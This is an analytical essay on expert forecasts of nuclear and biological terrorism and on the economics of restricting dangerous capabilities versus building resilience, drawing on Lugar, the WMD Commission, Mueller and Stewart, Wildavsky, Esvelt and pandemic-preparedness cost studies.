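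Individual answers varied widely around the averages. Answers to the ten-year nuclear question ranged from zero to 100 per cent, and the four people who answered 100 were wrong. Booker and colleagues also found unusually many answers between 50 and 59 per cent compared with the ranges on either side. They suspect that many experts wrote down exactly 50, which may be a way of saying "I don't know". In an illustrative Bayesian calculation, they treat the answers as a starting belief and update it on the absence of attacks. The average ten-year nuclear estimate falls only from 29.2 to 23.2 per cent, because such widely spread opinions already allowed for a decade without attacks.

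Lugar's choice of experts probably pushed the estimates up. He wanted non-proliferation to get more attention, selected people whose opinions he valued, and phoned some of them to encourage a reply. Nearly four fifths said their own country spent too little on non-proliferation, and nobody said it spent too much. The appendix to Baxter, Booker and Scouras (2024) quotes a *Wall Street Journal* column by Carl Bialik, who argued that arms experts have a natural bias towards overstating risk because greater risk makes their expertise more valuable. That may be unfair to individuals, but people who think a threat is negligible seldom spend a career on it. Lugar's experts also expected four new nuclear states within ten years, but only North Korea became one.

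Lugar said plainly that the survey was not a scientific poll, but most of those who cited it ignored this. Booker and colleagues found 119 documents that referred to the survey between 2005 and mid-2023, and classed 105 of them (88 per cent) as uncritical. The 105 include 15 documents that questioned the method but used the numbers anyway. Without those, the share is 76 per cent.

Some writers also made the forecast stronger or narrower than it was. The Bellona Foundation, an environmental group, announced a 70 per cent chance of "a nuclear terrorist act" within the decade, although Lugar's 70 per cent covered all four kinds of attack. Baxter and colleagues also quote a paper by Edieal Pinker that puts the chance of a nuclear attack on the United States at 29.2 per cent, whereas Lugar had asked about the whole world. A policymaker who knew the survey only from such citations would have thought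 the experts were far more alarmed than they were.

### A second survey of experts

Boddie, Watson and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat*, used a more careful method, a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and then answer again. Anonymity is supposed to keep the group from deferring to its most prominent members. The survey ran for two rounds and had 59 participants from fields such as biology, public health, counterterrorism and non-proliferation. One question concerned the chance of a large-scale biological attack within ten years.

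Boddie (2015), in *Assessing the Biological Threat*, told diplomats in Geneva that the surveyed experts disagreed widely about the threat. Feedback between survey rounds had not brought their views together. They did agree that a state was significantly less likely to use biological weapons than terrorists or other non-state groups were. They rated religious extremists the most likely attackers, though not by a statistically significant margin over other non-state groups. Their charted estimates of the chance that intelligence agencies would get usable warning of an attack run from 5 to 75 per cent.

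The ten years ended in 2025 without any publicly known attack of this kind. That refutes the forecasts of participants who were certain of one, but only slightly weakens forecasts of even odds. Policymakers should have been wary of quoting an average even before the deadline, because the forecasts were so spread out. If half of a group says 5 per cent and the other half says 95, the average is 50 per cent, which nobody in the group believes.

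### The Graham–Talent commission

The commission forecast that an attack by the end of 2013 was more likely than not unless the world acted "decisively and with great urgency", and that terrorists were more likely to obtain and use a biological weapon than a nuclear one. This is a weak version of the belief that an attack is inevitable if nobody acts, since "more likely than not" can mean 51 per cent.

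Others often dropped the condition when they repeated the forecast. Suk, Zmorzynska and colleagues (2011) left out the "unless" when they reported, in *Dual-Use Research and Technological Diffusion*, that the commission thought an attack by 2013 "very likely". According to the Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings*, the prediction drew more attention and criticism than the recommendations.

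Those recommendations covered both prevention and response. *The Clock Is Ticking*, a later progress report by the WMD Commission, counts 13 of them, with 49 actions in total. To prevent attacks, the commission wanted the government to do more to limit the spread of biological weapons, make life scientists more alert to security, safeguard nuclear material, strengthen the Non-Proliferation Treaty and stop new countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. For the response, Government Technology reported that the commission called for better ways to inform citizens about possible attacks, a coordinated public response and improved communications. By 2010 the commission was also pressing for more vaccines and other medical countermeasures. The commissioners evidently thought prevention was still worthwhile even though they considered an attack probable.

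Critics doubted the forecast from the start. *The bioscience revolution & the biological weapons threat* observed that the text of the commission's report arguably did not support it. Leitenberg noted that the commission itself had accepted intelligence estimates that terrorists' biological capabilities were rudimentary. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation said that many bioterrorism scenarios used unrealistic values for how a disease behaves and ignored the organisational and technical difficulties an attacker would face. An attack was still possible, but the commission gave too little support for putting its probability above 50 per cent within five years.

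### Averted or overstated?

The commission's defenders can argue that its warning helped prevent an attack. On bioterrorism, Mauroni suggests that the American campaign against al-Qaeda may have disrupted terrorists' plans, or that terrorists may never have been very interested or capable. He doubts that good policy was the main reason no attack occurred. A third possibility is that the risk was real, nobody did much about it, and the world was lucky. The absence of an attack is consistent with all three explanations, so telling them apart requires evidence of what happened before the deadline.

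If preventive action averted attacks, there should be evidence of serious projects that it stopped. Leitenberg's account of al-Qaeda offers a partial example. Between 1997 and 2001 the group tried to obtain a disease-causing strain of anthrax in Afghanistan, and allied soldiers seized its facilities in December 2001. The seizure interrupted a real project, but Leitenberg judges that the project had barely got past speculation, and he found no sign that the group resumed it. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo also failed to obtain a disease-causing strain of anthrax or botulism bacteria. Its biological programme failed through incompetence rather than police intervention, which suggests that the threat was overstated.

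It also matters whether governments did what the forecaster asked. If they did little and no attack came, the forecast can't be credited with preventing one. The commission's own report card of January 2010 gave the government an F for its ability to respond rapidly to a biological attack. But response capacity could prevent an attack only by discouraging attackers. A good vaccine stockpile, for example, should reduce the number of deaths per attack. Years without attacks can therefore be evidence that restriction or detection worked, or that there were no capable enemies, but they are poor evidence that response measures worked.

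Danzig (2009), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Bioterrorism and What to Do About It*, explained that governments can restrict nuclear weapons by controlling a few things: plutonium and highly enriched uranium, the equipment that produces them, finished warheads and tests. He judged these controls imperfect but impressive. The number of nuclear states had grown only from five to nine, and nobody had found a nuclear weapon in terrorists' hands. By contrast, people can collect many dangerous microbes from soil or infected animals, and Danzig saw no strategy that would appreciably slow the spread of biological weapons.

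So restriction may well have helped prevent nuclear terrorism, and Allison's warning may have helped prevent the attack it predicted. Restriction is a much less convincing explanation for the absence of mass-casualty bioterrorism, because biology was restricted so little. More likely, few groups tried and those that did lacked the skill. However, Danzig expected the biological danger to grow, and a warning that came too early may still be right that the risk is rising.

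Another clue is whether the forecaster had evidence about attackers or only about targets. Leitenberg criticises an American official who illustrated "the current biological threat environment" with the effects of an attack on Providence, Rhode Island. That scenario shows how vulnerable a city is, but not whether anyone can carry out the attack or intends to. The Belfer Center's *Better Threat Assessments Needed on Dual-Use Science* similarly criticises many assessments for dwelling on narrow technical details and neglecting the social factors that affect what terrorists do. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* questions the assumption that terrorists want mass-casualty biological weapons. Governments may have secret evidence about attackers, but one that had foiled a major biological plot would have had strong reasons to announce it eventually.

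The worst biological attack of the period was the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people. In 2008 the FBI named Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's infectious disease laboratory, as the sender. Warnings had mostly described international terrorist groups, and preparations aimed at those groups would have done little to stop a trusted employee. Leitenberg also fears that repeated warnings may become self-fulfilling, because terrorists learn from them why biological weapons would be useful.

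Forecasters could make warnings easier to judge by giving two probabilities for a precisely defined event, one if governments act and one if they don't. The Forecasting Research Institute did something close to this in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, which asked experts to estimate the yearly risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, and how particular AI capabilities and safeguards would change it. Governments could then check which conditions had been met before interpreting a year without such an epidemic.

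## If misuse is certain, is restriction still worth its cost?

Suppose the forecasters are right and an attack will come sooner or later. A government must still decide how much to spend on making attacks less likely and how much on making them less harmful. Economists have studied this choice since 1972, when Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker published a theory of how people deal with the risk of a loss. Ehrlich and Becker called spending that lowers the probability of a loss self-protection, and spending that lowers its size self-insurance. For a homeowner worried about fire, replacing old wiring is self-protection and installing sprinklers is self-insurance. Restriction is a form of self-protection, and resilience is mostly self-insurance. Detection can be either, since it may let police stop a plot or let doctors treat the victims sooner.

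### Does preparing make prevention less worthwhile?

Spending on restriction usually makes spending on response less valuable, and vice versa. If ten attacks a year would each kill 100 people, a vaccine that halves the deaths per attack saves 500 lives a year. If licensing has already halved the number of attacks, the same vaccine saves only 250. Licensing likewise saves fewer lives where there is already a vaccine, so a government with a good vaccine should be willing to pay less for licensing than a government without one, though both may still be worth funding. An exception is when response capacity is limited. If a city's hospitals can cope with one attack a month but not three, a restriction that makes attacks rarer also makes the hospitals more effective.

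Insurers worry that people will take less care once someone else will pay for their losses, a problem called moral hazard. Ehrlich and Becker argued that insurance can instead encourage prevention if the insurer can see what precautions a customer takes and lowers the premium accordingly. Moral hazard arises when the premium doesn't depend on how careful the customer is.

A country can seldom buy insurance against a war or an epidemic, so it has to insure itself. In *National Adversity*, Ihori and McGuire (2008) apply the theory to whole countries and argue that a government can create moral hazard for itself. They imagine an island that floods every second year. Six-foot dikes would reduce flooding to one year in six, and 15-foot dikes to one year in eleven. The islanders can also store food in dry years to eat during the next flood.

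To add a number to their story, suppose a flood destroys 66 tonnes of food. Without dikes, the islanders can even out their consumption by storing 33 tonnes each dry year, which leaves them 33 tonnes short every year. With 6-foot dikes, they have five dry years to prepare, so they need to store only 11 tonnes a year, or 6 tonnes with 15-foot dikes. The lower dikes therefore save the islanders 22 tonnes a year by giving them more dry years to fill the food store.

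Suppose instead that separate ministries run the dikes and the food store. Officials at the dike ministry notice that people eat as much in a flood year as in a dry one, conclude that floods do no harm, and stop building dikes. The other ministry then has to store 33 tonnes a year again. The dike officials overlooked how much less food their colleagues had to store because of the dikes, and did not mean to shift the burden onto them. Ihori and McGuire conclude that, without coordination, self-insurance can drive out self-protection completely, and that governments pay too little attention to reducing the chance of war and catastrophe.

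The argument is theoretical, so it shows how this mistake could happen but not how often governments make it. The extreme result also depends on a store that makes up for the whole loss. Cook and Graham observe that Ehrlich and Becker's theory covers goods that the market values properly, and that irreplaceable goods need a separate theory. A store can replace lost grain but not people who die in an epidemic, so health officials are unlikely to conclude that epidemics do no harm. A milder version of the mistake is plausible. An agency that licenses laboratories may get no credit for the vaccine doses its licensing makes unnecessary, and so may receive too small a budget. Whether preparation also makes the public care less about prevention is a separate, empirical question.

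### Why an early attack favours preparation

A simple model with invented numbers shows why people who expect an attack soon tend to favour preparing for it. A single catastrophe causes a loss L of 100 and arrives at a constant hazard rate λ. Future losses count for less than present ones, at a discount rate r of 3 per cent a year. The chance that the catastrophe arrives in a short interval Δt around time t is about λe^(−λt)Δt, and discounting multiplies the loss by e^(−rt). Adding up over all future times gives a present cost of

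λL / (λ + r).

The catastrophe is certain to come eventually in every case below. Restriction halves λ, and resilience cuts L by 40 per cent.

| | Hazard rate 10% a year | Hazard rate 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Present cost with neither measure | 76.9 | 25.0 |
| Saved by restriction | 14.4 | 10.7 |
| Saved by resilience | 30.8 | 10.0 |

At a hazard rate of 10 per cent a year, restriction extends the average wait from 10 years to 20. The catastrophe still comes fairly soon, so it is much better to reduce the damage. At 1 per cent, the average wait goes from 100 years to 200, and restriction comes out slightly ahead. The ranking changes at 1.5 per cent. The case for preparing is therefore right in its central claim that the sooner a catastrophe is likely to come, the less a given percentage cut in its hazard rate is worth compared with a given percentage cut in its harm.

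This result depends heavily on the discount rate, r. Halving the hazard rate reduces the present value of the loss by a share r / (λ + 2r), which is 19 per cent at the higher hazard rate and 43 per cent at the lower one. If r is zero, there is no reduction, because the same loss counts just as much when it comes later. In this special case, "it will happen anyway, so why bother preventing it?" is a valid argument. But few people are indifferent between a catastrophe next year and the same catastrophe in fifty years. Even someone who refuses to discount future deaths can value the years that people get to live in the meantime, which the formula leaves out.

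### What delay buys

A stronger reason to value delay is that defences can improve. Suppose L falls by 5 per cent a year as doctors develop better treatments and engineers repair weaknesses. The present cost becomes λL / (λ + r + 5%), which is 55.6 at a hazard rate of 10 per cent. Halving λ then saves 17.1, or 31 per cent of the present cost, up from 19 per cent. Resilience still saves more, at 22.2, but its lead is much smaller. The hazard rate below which halving λ saves more than resilience rises from 1.5 to 4 per cent.

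Restriction prevents more harm when defences improve steadily than when they stand still (17.1 against 14.4), even though there is less harm to prevent. Steady preparation therefore makes delay more valuable, whereas preparation usually makes it less valuable. A government that plans to improve its defences over the next twenty years has a good reason to restrict a dangerous capability in the meantime, even if it thinks the restriction will eventually fail.

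The gain from delay depends on how people use the time. If nobody works on defences, it goes back to 14.4. If attackers' methods improve instead, so that L grows by 2 per cent a year, halving the hazard rate saves only 8 per cent of the present cost. A restriction can also obstruct the defenders. If it halved the hazard rate but stopped the 5 per cent yearly improvement, for instance by keeping vaccine researchers away from a virus, the present cost would be 62.5 with the restriction, compared with 55.6 without it.

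### Attacks that recur

The model includes only one catastrophe. If attacks of the same size recur at rate λ, the present value of the expected losses is λL / r, which changes the result considerably. The table compares the three versions at a hazard rate of 10 per cent a year.

| | Present cost | Saved by restriction | Saved by resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| One catastrophe, constant loss | 76.9 | 14.4 (19%) | 30.8 (40%) |
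| One catastrophe, loss falls 5% a year | 55.6 | 17.1 (31%) | 22.2 (40%) |
| Repeated catastrophes, constant loss | 333.3 | 166.7 (50%) | 133.3 (40%) |

If attacks recur, halving their number halves the total harm at any hazard rate, so restriction is the better measure at 10 per cent a year as well as at 1 per cent. A higher hazard rate raises the value of restriction and resilience in the same proportion, so it gives no reason to prefer resilience.

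The case for shifting money to resilience is therefore strongest for a single decisive event, such as an attack that would end a society or change it so much that a second was unlikely, and weakest for repeated events such as computer intrusions. Yet people who call attacks inevitable often mean that there will be many. They may still be right to favour resilience if it is cheaper or more effective, but they would need to show directly that it is.

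### Losses beyond recovery

In the model, a 40 per cent cut in the loss also counts the same way at every scale. But a society might be able to recover from any loss up to 80 and collapse above that. If an attack would cause a loss of 100, resilience reduces it to 60 and saves the society's whole future, which is worth far more than the model's estimate. If the attack would cause a loss of 200, a 40 per cent cut leaves 120, and the society still collapses.

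In the second case, the main benefits still available are delay and research that might one day bring the loss within the limit. The civilisation-ending pathogen that Bostrom imagined would be an example. People who believe such a pathogen is coming have reason to accept the burdens of restriction unless they can describe a defence that would keep the damage below the point of collapse.

### Attackers who switch methods

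Restriction may also lead attackers to switch methods. For example, a control on laboratory materials might block ten attacks that would have killed 100 people each. If half the blocked attackers turn to bombs that kill 20 people each, the control saves 900 lives instead of 1,000. If they all switch to another pathogen that is just as deadly and as easy to get, it saves none.

Displacement matters most when attackers have a close substitute, such as an unguarded railway station similar to the guarded one. It matters much less when the restricted method is far deadlier than the alternatives, because a restriction that pushes a would-be mass murderer from an engineered virus to a truck bomb has achieved most of its purpose.

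Resilience can also displace attacks. Concrete barriers around one building may lead a bomber to attack the building next door, and a vaccine against one disease gives an attacker a reason to choose another. The owner of the fortified building gains while the neighbour loses, so private owners may spend more on barriers than is good for the public. Hospitals that can treat victims of many kinds of attack cause less displacement, because they still help when an attacker switches targets.

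### Lost benefits and published knowledge

Dangerous technologies are usually useful too. If restricting one loses society 0.5 a year in medical research, on the scale where the catastrophe is a loss of 100, the present value of the lost research is 0.5 divided by 3 per cent, or 16.7. That is more than restriction saves at either hazard rate in the single-catastrophe model with constant losses. A fair comparison of restriction with resilience has to include this loss, and also has to count that resilience usually leaves the technology in use and that spending on pandemic preparedness helps against natural outbreaks.

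Restriction partly makes up for this because a government can lift it later, whereas nobody can recall a published method. Suppose a method is equally likely to bring a benefit of 10 or a harm of 30. Publishing it now is worth −10 on average, and never publishing it is worth 0. If a year of study would show which it is, but the delay would reduce the benefit to 9, then waiting and publishing only if the method is safe is worth 4.5 on average. That is better than either alternative, provided that no one else publishes during the year.

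### How many attacks would justify the spending?

All these calculations need a hazard rate, and experts disagree about it by large factors. Break-even analysis works backwards instead, by asking how often attacks would have to occur for a measure to pay for itself:

attacks needed per year = yearly cost / (loss per attack × share of the risk removed).

If each attack would cause $100 billion in damage, a measure that costs $5 billion a year and halves expected losses breaks even when one attack per decade would otherwise occur. An official who is certain of an attack but expects only one per century should pay no more than $500 million a year for it. These figures are the same whether the measure halves the number of attacks or the damage from each.

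In *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (2011), the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart applied this method to the increase in American homeland security spending after 11 September 2001, which they put at $75 billion a year by 2009. They assumed that older security measures and a more alert public together removed 50 per cent of the risk, and that the new spending removed another 45 per cent. They intended these assumptions to favour the new spending. They note, for example, that passengers and crew stopped the airline bombers of 2001 and 2009 after the new airport screening had missed them.

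| Loss per attack | Example | Attacks needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | High estimate for a small successful attack | 1,667 a year |
| $5 billion | Upper estimate for the London bombings of 2005 | 33 a year |
| $200 billion | 11 September 2001 | About 1 a year |
| $5 trillion | Nuclear bomb at Grand Central Terminal, New York | 1 in 30 years |

These are attacks that would succeed if there were no security measures. In the top row, the new spending would stop 45 per cent of the 1,667 attacks, or 750. At $100 million each, those come to $75 billion. Since nothing suggests that terrorists would otherwise have carried out hundreds of such attacks a year, Mueller and Stewart conclude that the spending increase was excessive.

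They also cite the insurance market. In 2009 the median premium for terrorism cover on a $303 million property was $9,541 a year, which implies that insurers put the yearly chance of losing the property below one in 30,000. This is useful evidence because insurers lose money if they guess too low. But the federal government was reinsuring them at the time, so the premium may understate the risk.

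The Cato Institute's *Countering Terrorism in the United States* (2017) does a similar calculation in lives. At $15 million per life saved, the $72 billion the government spent on domestic counterterrorism in 2016 would have had to prevent about 4,800 deaths that year to be justified. Islamist extremists had killed about seven people a year in the United States since the 2001 attacks.

One objection is that so few people died because the spending worked. Mueller and Stewart answer that American deaths from terrorism would have to rise thirty-five-fold, to more than 3,000 a year, before the risk approached the level that regulators conventionally call unacceptable. The plots that police had uncovered since 2001 would have killed far fewer people even if all of them had succeeded. This answer is strong for bombs and shootings, since there are many known plots to examine, but weaker for kinds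 of attack that hardly anyone has attempted.

The $75 billion excludes many burdens on the public. Airport delays led some passengers to drive short distances instead of flying, and Mueller and Stewart cite an estimate that this caused 500 or more extra road deaths a year. By comparison, Muslim extremists killed 200 to 300 people a year worldwide, outside war zones, in the years after 2001.

### Replies about extreme losses

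The bottom row of the table is the most difficult for Mueller and Stewart's argument. If a $5 trillion nuclear attack had a 1 per cent yearly chance without security measures, the new spending would produce a net loss of $53 billion a year. If the chance was 5 per cent, it would produce a net gain of $38 billion. Whether the spending is worthwhile depends on a probability that nobody can observe in the historical record, because it is the chance of an attack on a country with no security measures.

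Mueller and Stewart argue that risk analysis is sound even when a tiny probability multiplies an enormous loss, though some people conclude that it breaks down there. They think the difficulty lies in how people use the result. In their view, anyone who thinks a nuclear attack dangerously likely should spend money on preventing nuclear terrorism, not tens of billions a year on general protection. By their formula, a $5 billion programme that halved the risk of a $5 trillion attack would pay for itself if the attack would otherwise happen once in 500 years. So break-even analysis can justify a restriction aimed at the worst weapons while counting heavily against broad security spending.

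The reply is less satisfying for losses without a clear upper limit. If a catastrophe would cost $500 trillion, the same programme would need to prevent only one in 50,000 years to justify its cost. Nobody can say with confidence whether a new kind of attack is more or less likely than that, and almost any measure with a real effect would pass this test. A government would then have to rank measures by how much risk each removes per dollar and compare them with ordinary ways of saving lives. Mueller and Stewart cite an estimate that $2 billion spent on immunisation and nutrition could save over 1.5 million people.

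Treating an attack as certain makes such comparisons impossible, because it removes probability from the calculation. Mueller and Stewart describe a scoring method at the Department of Homeland Security that had a similar effect. Officials gave each target up to 80 points for its vulnerability and the consequences of an attack, and up to 20 for the likelihood of an attack, then added the two scores. A target with the full 80 points and no chance of attack would outrank one with 55 points and the highest likelihood. The standard method is to multiply the two scores, which would give the safe target a zero. Mueller and Stewart quote the security analyst Bruce Schneier, who criticises people for imagining the worst outcome and then "acting as if it were a certainty".

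### Wildavsky and the unknown attack

The best-known case for resilience starts from ignorance of the future. The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who made this case most fully in *Searching for Safety* (1988), contrasted two strategies for dealing with danger. His *Anticipation Versus Resilience* defines anticipation as a central authority's effort to predict and prevent dangers before they do damage, and resilience as the capacity to cope with unexpected dangers once they have appeared and to learn from them. Banning a drug is anticipation, whereas an industry that can invent new drugs for new diseases provides resilience.

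Wildavsky uses "resilience" more narrowly than is usual in security policy. A stockpile of smallpox vaccine reduces the harm from an attack, but only if someone correctly predicted that the attack would use smallpox. A factory that can quickly switch from one vaccine to another is closer to what he meant.

Wildavsky thought resilience was a worse strategy than anticipation only when people know what will happen, when, how and how much, and then act on that knowledge. Short (1990), reviewing the book in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, reports that Wildavsky prefers anticipation only when people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it. If either condition is missing, a preventive measure may do more harm than good and use up resources that would have saved lives elsewhere.

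This is almost the opposite of arguing that society should prepare because an attack is certain. The more precisely officials can foresee an attack, the stronger the case for stopping it. If police know who will attack, with what and on which day, they should arrest the attacker rather than order more ambulances. The belief that somebody will eventually do something terrible supports resilience, in Wildavsky's sense, only because it includes none of these details.

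He had described the drawbacks of anticipation nine years earlier in *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter about the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that the evils people can imagine are endless compared with those that have happened. A society that guards against all of them uses up its reserves and puts large organisations in charge, which tend to respond slowly and all in the same way, so it does badly when something unexpected happens. He preferred to guard against only the most likely or most dangerous evils and deal with the rest as they came. But he wanted a balance, since leaving everything to resilience would overload society's capacity to respond.

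Wildavsky also made an exception for disasters that allow no second attempt. In *The Prophylactic Presidency* (1978), Wildavsky and Weiner wrote that if the slightest error could spread into a catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties they could not recover from. *Searching for Safety* likewise accepts that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. His theory therefore offers little support for abandoning restrictions on the worst weapons.

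Short thought Wildavsky still underestimated this exception. Damage to the biosphere, for example, might build up unnoticed, and trial and error would reveal the limit only after recovery was impossible. Short also objected that Wildavsky added up benefits and harms across society but said little about how they were distributed. People who suffer from someone else's error may take little comfort in what society learned from it. Short largely agreed with Wildavsky about biotechnology. The techniques had spread so far by 1990 that he doubted any policy could prevent large-scale advances, and he preferred flexible responses to rigid controls.

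Deliberate misuse creates a further difficulty, because Wildavsky drew his examples mainly from pollution, industrial safety, medicine and the natural world. An attacker, unlike a fault in a reactor, can study a correction and look for a way around it. Short points out that backup systems add safety only if they fail independently of the parts they replace. In accidents they often do, but a saboteur who knows that a hospital has an emergency generator can disable it before cutting the power.

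## What can response capacity and detection achieve?

Biological attack is the best test of how far preparation can replace prevention, because economists have estimated the cost of the defences in detail and many of these defences also work against natural disease. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has written one of the fullest plans. He expects thousands of people to gain the means to start a pandemic if current trends continue, but he still wants governments to begin by keeping those means from them.

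### Why Esvelt puts delay first

Esvelt (2022), in *Delay, Detect, Defend*, estimates that about 30,000 people with doctorates have the skills to assemble a virus from synthetic DNA by following published protocols. He argues that they could not have started a pandemic this way in 2022 because nobody had credibly identified a new virus capable of causing one. Once somebody publishes the genome of such a virus, he expects more than a thousand people to be able to make it. If the genomes of several such viruses were published, one person could release them all at once in busy airports.

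This belief is about what will happen if nothing changes. Esvelt (2021) told a congressional hearing that nobody was known to have a pandemic weapon, that thousands were likely to gain access to one in the near future, and that governments could delay or prevent this. He also distinguishes access from catastrophe. In the 2022 paper he calls the collapse he fears neither inevitable nor "especially likely". He compares it with a large nuclear war, saying governments can't tolerate even a tiny chance of one.

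Esvelt's estimate of access depends on written protocols replacing tacit knowledge. He cites research on how fast biological techniques spread, in which a typical advance reached undergraduates within about five years and high-school students within 12 or 13. The laboratory trial in which more than nine in ten novices failed is a reason to doubt that the ability to build viruses will spread on this timetable. But the trial is weak evidence about the 30,000 people in Esvelt's estimate, because they are trained scientists.

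Esvelt proposes delaying access with a treaty, modelled on the nuclear test ban, that would prohibit the few experiments that reveal whether a virus could cause a pandemic. Research institutions would also have to insure against catastrophes their work made possible, and every firm that makes DNA would have to screen its orders. He thinks screening could cut unauthorised access more than a hundredfold. He wants governments to sequence the genetic material in airport sewage to detect outbreaks early. His proposed defences are comfortable, reliable respirators for essential workers, rapid tests for everyone, and ceiling lamps whose ultraviolet light kills airborne viruses but appears not to penetrate the outer layers of human skin and eyes.

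Delay comes first because the other layers are slow or unfinished. The American government and the G7 aim to have a vaccine within 100 days of sequencing a new virus. Omicron, a variant of the Covid-19 virus, had infected a quarter of Americans and as many as half of Europeans 100 days after it was sequenced. A virus released in several airports would spread even faster. Nobody had yet designed the respirators Esvelt wanted or tested how far the lamps reduce infections among people. Governments cannot rely on deterrence in the meantime, because the attackers Esvelt calls zealots, like Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, would ignore threats of punishment.

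Esvelt claims that the delaying policies would cost governments nothing and barely slow science. He supports this with a calculation about programmes that search for dangerous viruses in animals. He argues that the number of viruses in nature capable of causing a pandemic is, at any time, over a hundred times the number of severe natural pandemics in a century, so any one of them has less than a 1 per cent chance of causing a natural pandemic within the century. If each virus that scientists identify has a 1 per cent chance *per year* of deliberate release, the expected number of releases is one per virus per century. Identifying the virus would then kill about a hundred people for every one it could save.

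The 1 per cent figure is a judgement based on a few past cases, such as Seiichi Endo, the trained virologist who started Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme. But if Esvelt's other assumptions are right, identification does more harm than good at any rate above 0.01 per cent a year, so his conclusion would hold even if the 1 per cent were much too high. A stronger objection is that identifying viruses has other benefits, such as guiding vaccine research. Esvelt denies that the banned experiments would help with that.

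The respirators would be useful against almost any airborne agent, whereas a skilled attacker could engineer a virus to evade a known vaccine. They are therefore closer to Wildavsky's idea of resilience than a vaccine stockpile is. Esvelt thinks that equipping essential workers, about a seventh of the population, would cost less than $300 per person. If he means per worker, a country of 70 million people would pay less than $3 billion. The aim would be to keep food, water, power, policing and hospitals running while everyone else stayed at home.

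### What early vaccine capacity is worth

Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023), in *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, estimated the value of building vaccine factories before the next pandemic instead of during it. They used a record of epidemics since 1600 to estimate how much rarer large outbreaks are than small ones. They then used the latest 20 years of that record to estimate how often outbreaks of any size now occur. From these, they estimated about a 1 per cent chance each year of a pandemic at least as severe as Covid-19.

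They valued each death at $1.3 million, added lost output and lost schooling, and estimated the expected global loss at $712 billion a year, 73 per cent of it from deaths. This is an average, and the loss would be far smaller in most years and far larger in a few. In *The Value of Pandemic Preparedness*, an earlier presentation of the work, Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2022) had put the loss at $800 billion.

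The figure also includes an adjustment for economic growth. Losses rise with income per head, which grows at a rate y of 1.6 per cent a year, and the discount rate r is 4 per cent. The constant yearly loss with the same present value is

expected loss in the first year × r / (r − y).

The first-year loss is about $427 billion, and the formula raises it by two thirds. At a discount rate of 2 per cent, the $427 billion becomes $2.1 trillion.

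The programme would spend $60 billion at the start and $5 billion a year afterwards. The world could then vaccinate 70 per cent of its population within six months of a new virus appearing, about seven months sooner than without the programme. The table gives present values in billions of dollars and counts only the next pandemic that is at least half as severe as Covid-19.

| | Factories built in advance | Factories built during the pandemic | Difference |
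|---|---|---|---|
| Harm averted by vaccination | 785 | 246 | 539 |
| Cost | 50 | 15 | 35 |
| Net benefit | 735 | 231 | 504 |

The comparison is demanding because the middle column already includes a crash programme in which firms build factories before their vaccines have passed trials. The programme being assessed also remains worthwhile under much less favourable assumptions. Halving the chance of a pandemic lowers the gain from $504 billion to $293 billion, and raising the discount rate to 6 per cent lowers it to $328 billion. Pandemics would have to be 20 times rarer than the record suggests before the costs exceeded the benefits. The United States would gain $61 billion from such a programme even if no other country took part.

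A more important assumption is that vaccines can prevent half of the harm that remains after treatments, contact tracing and other measures. If they could prevent only 30 per cent, the gain would fall to $288 billion. The programme is an excellent investment, but the expected loss from the next pandemic is $8.4 trillion in present value, and vaccination averts about 9 per cent of it in the model, even with the new factories.

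### From natural outbreaks to attacks

The 1 per cent yearly chance of a pandemic comes entirely from natural epidemics, so it does not apply to attacks. Faster vaccination would have the same value in an attack if the attacker used one agent and a vaccine worked against it. If attacks were as frequent as natural pandemics and equally treatable, the chance of a pandemic would double, and the gain from the programme would rise to $749 billion. About two thirds of that gain would remain if there were no attacks. A government can therefore justify the factories without believing that misuse is inevitable or even likely.

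The estimate that some vaccine will succeed applies less well to a deliberate attack. Glennerster and colleagues put the chance at 80 per cent, which is optimistic for an agent that somebody chose because no vaccine works against it. If an attacker released several agents at once, factories would also have to divide their output among several vaccines, and a release in many cities would leave less time to distribute the doses.

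Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, asked what health spending would achieve against attacks alone. They started from a World Bank estimate that it would cost $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year to bring human and animal health systems everywhere up to minimum international standards, and that this would prevent at least a fifth of pandemics. They put the cost for a century at $250 billion and assumed that the same spending would cut deaths from ordinary biological attacks by 20 per cent. The cost of each year of life saved is then

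cost / (number of attacks × years of life lost per attack × share of the risk removed).

They counted 50 years of life for each death.

| Deaths per attack | Attacks expected per century | Cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 100 | $25 million–$250 million |
| 100–1,000 | 10 | $2.5 million–$25 million |
| 10,000–100,000 | 1 | $250,000–$2.5 million |

Rich countries usually consider anything below $100,000 a reasonable price for a year of healthy life, so this spending is poor value against the kinds of attack that have happened before. Millett and Snyder-Beattie argue that its main benefit is preventing human extinction. They assume that better health systems would cut this risk by only 1 per cent, because anyone able to cause extinction would probably design the disease to defeat medicine. But if humanity would otherwise last another 1.6 million years with a population of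 10 billion, extinction would eliminate about 10^16 years of life. The cost per year of life saved then falls to between 12 cents and $1,600.

That result depends on giving full weight to people in the distant future and on very uncertain probabilities. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the cost is $1,300 to $52,000 if the chance of extinction comes from an informal survey of conference participants, but at least $190,000 under the two more cautious models. Only the first range is competitive with ordinary health care.

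The calculation also omits attacks that would kill more than 100,000 people without causing extinction, which may account for much of the risk. If there is a one in ten chance per century of an attack that kills 10 million people, the same spending would save 10 million years of life in expectation, at $25,000 each. The calculation counts the whole $250 billion as spending on attacks, although the clinics would spend nearly all their time on natural disease. That is the main reason the return looks so much worse than the return on vaccine factories. Millett and Snyder-Beattie also recommend some much cheaper measures, such as more staff for the Biological Weapons Convention, whose support unit had three people and cost less than $1 million a year.

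### Finding the plotter

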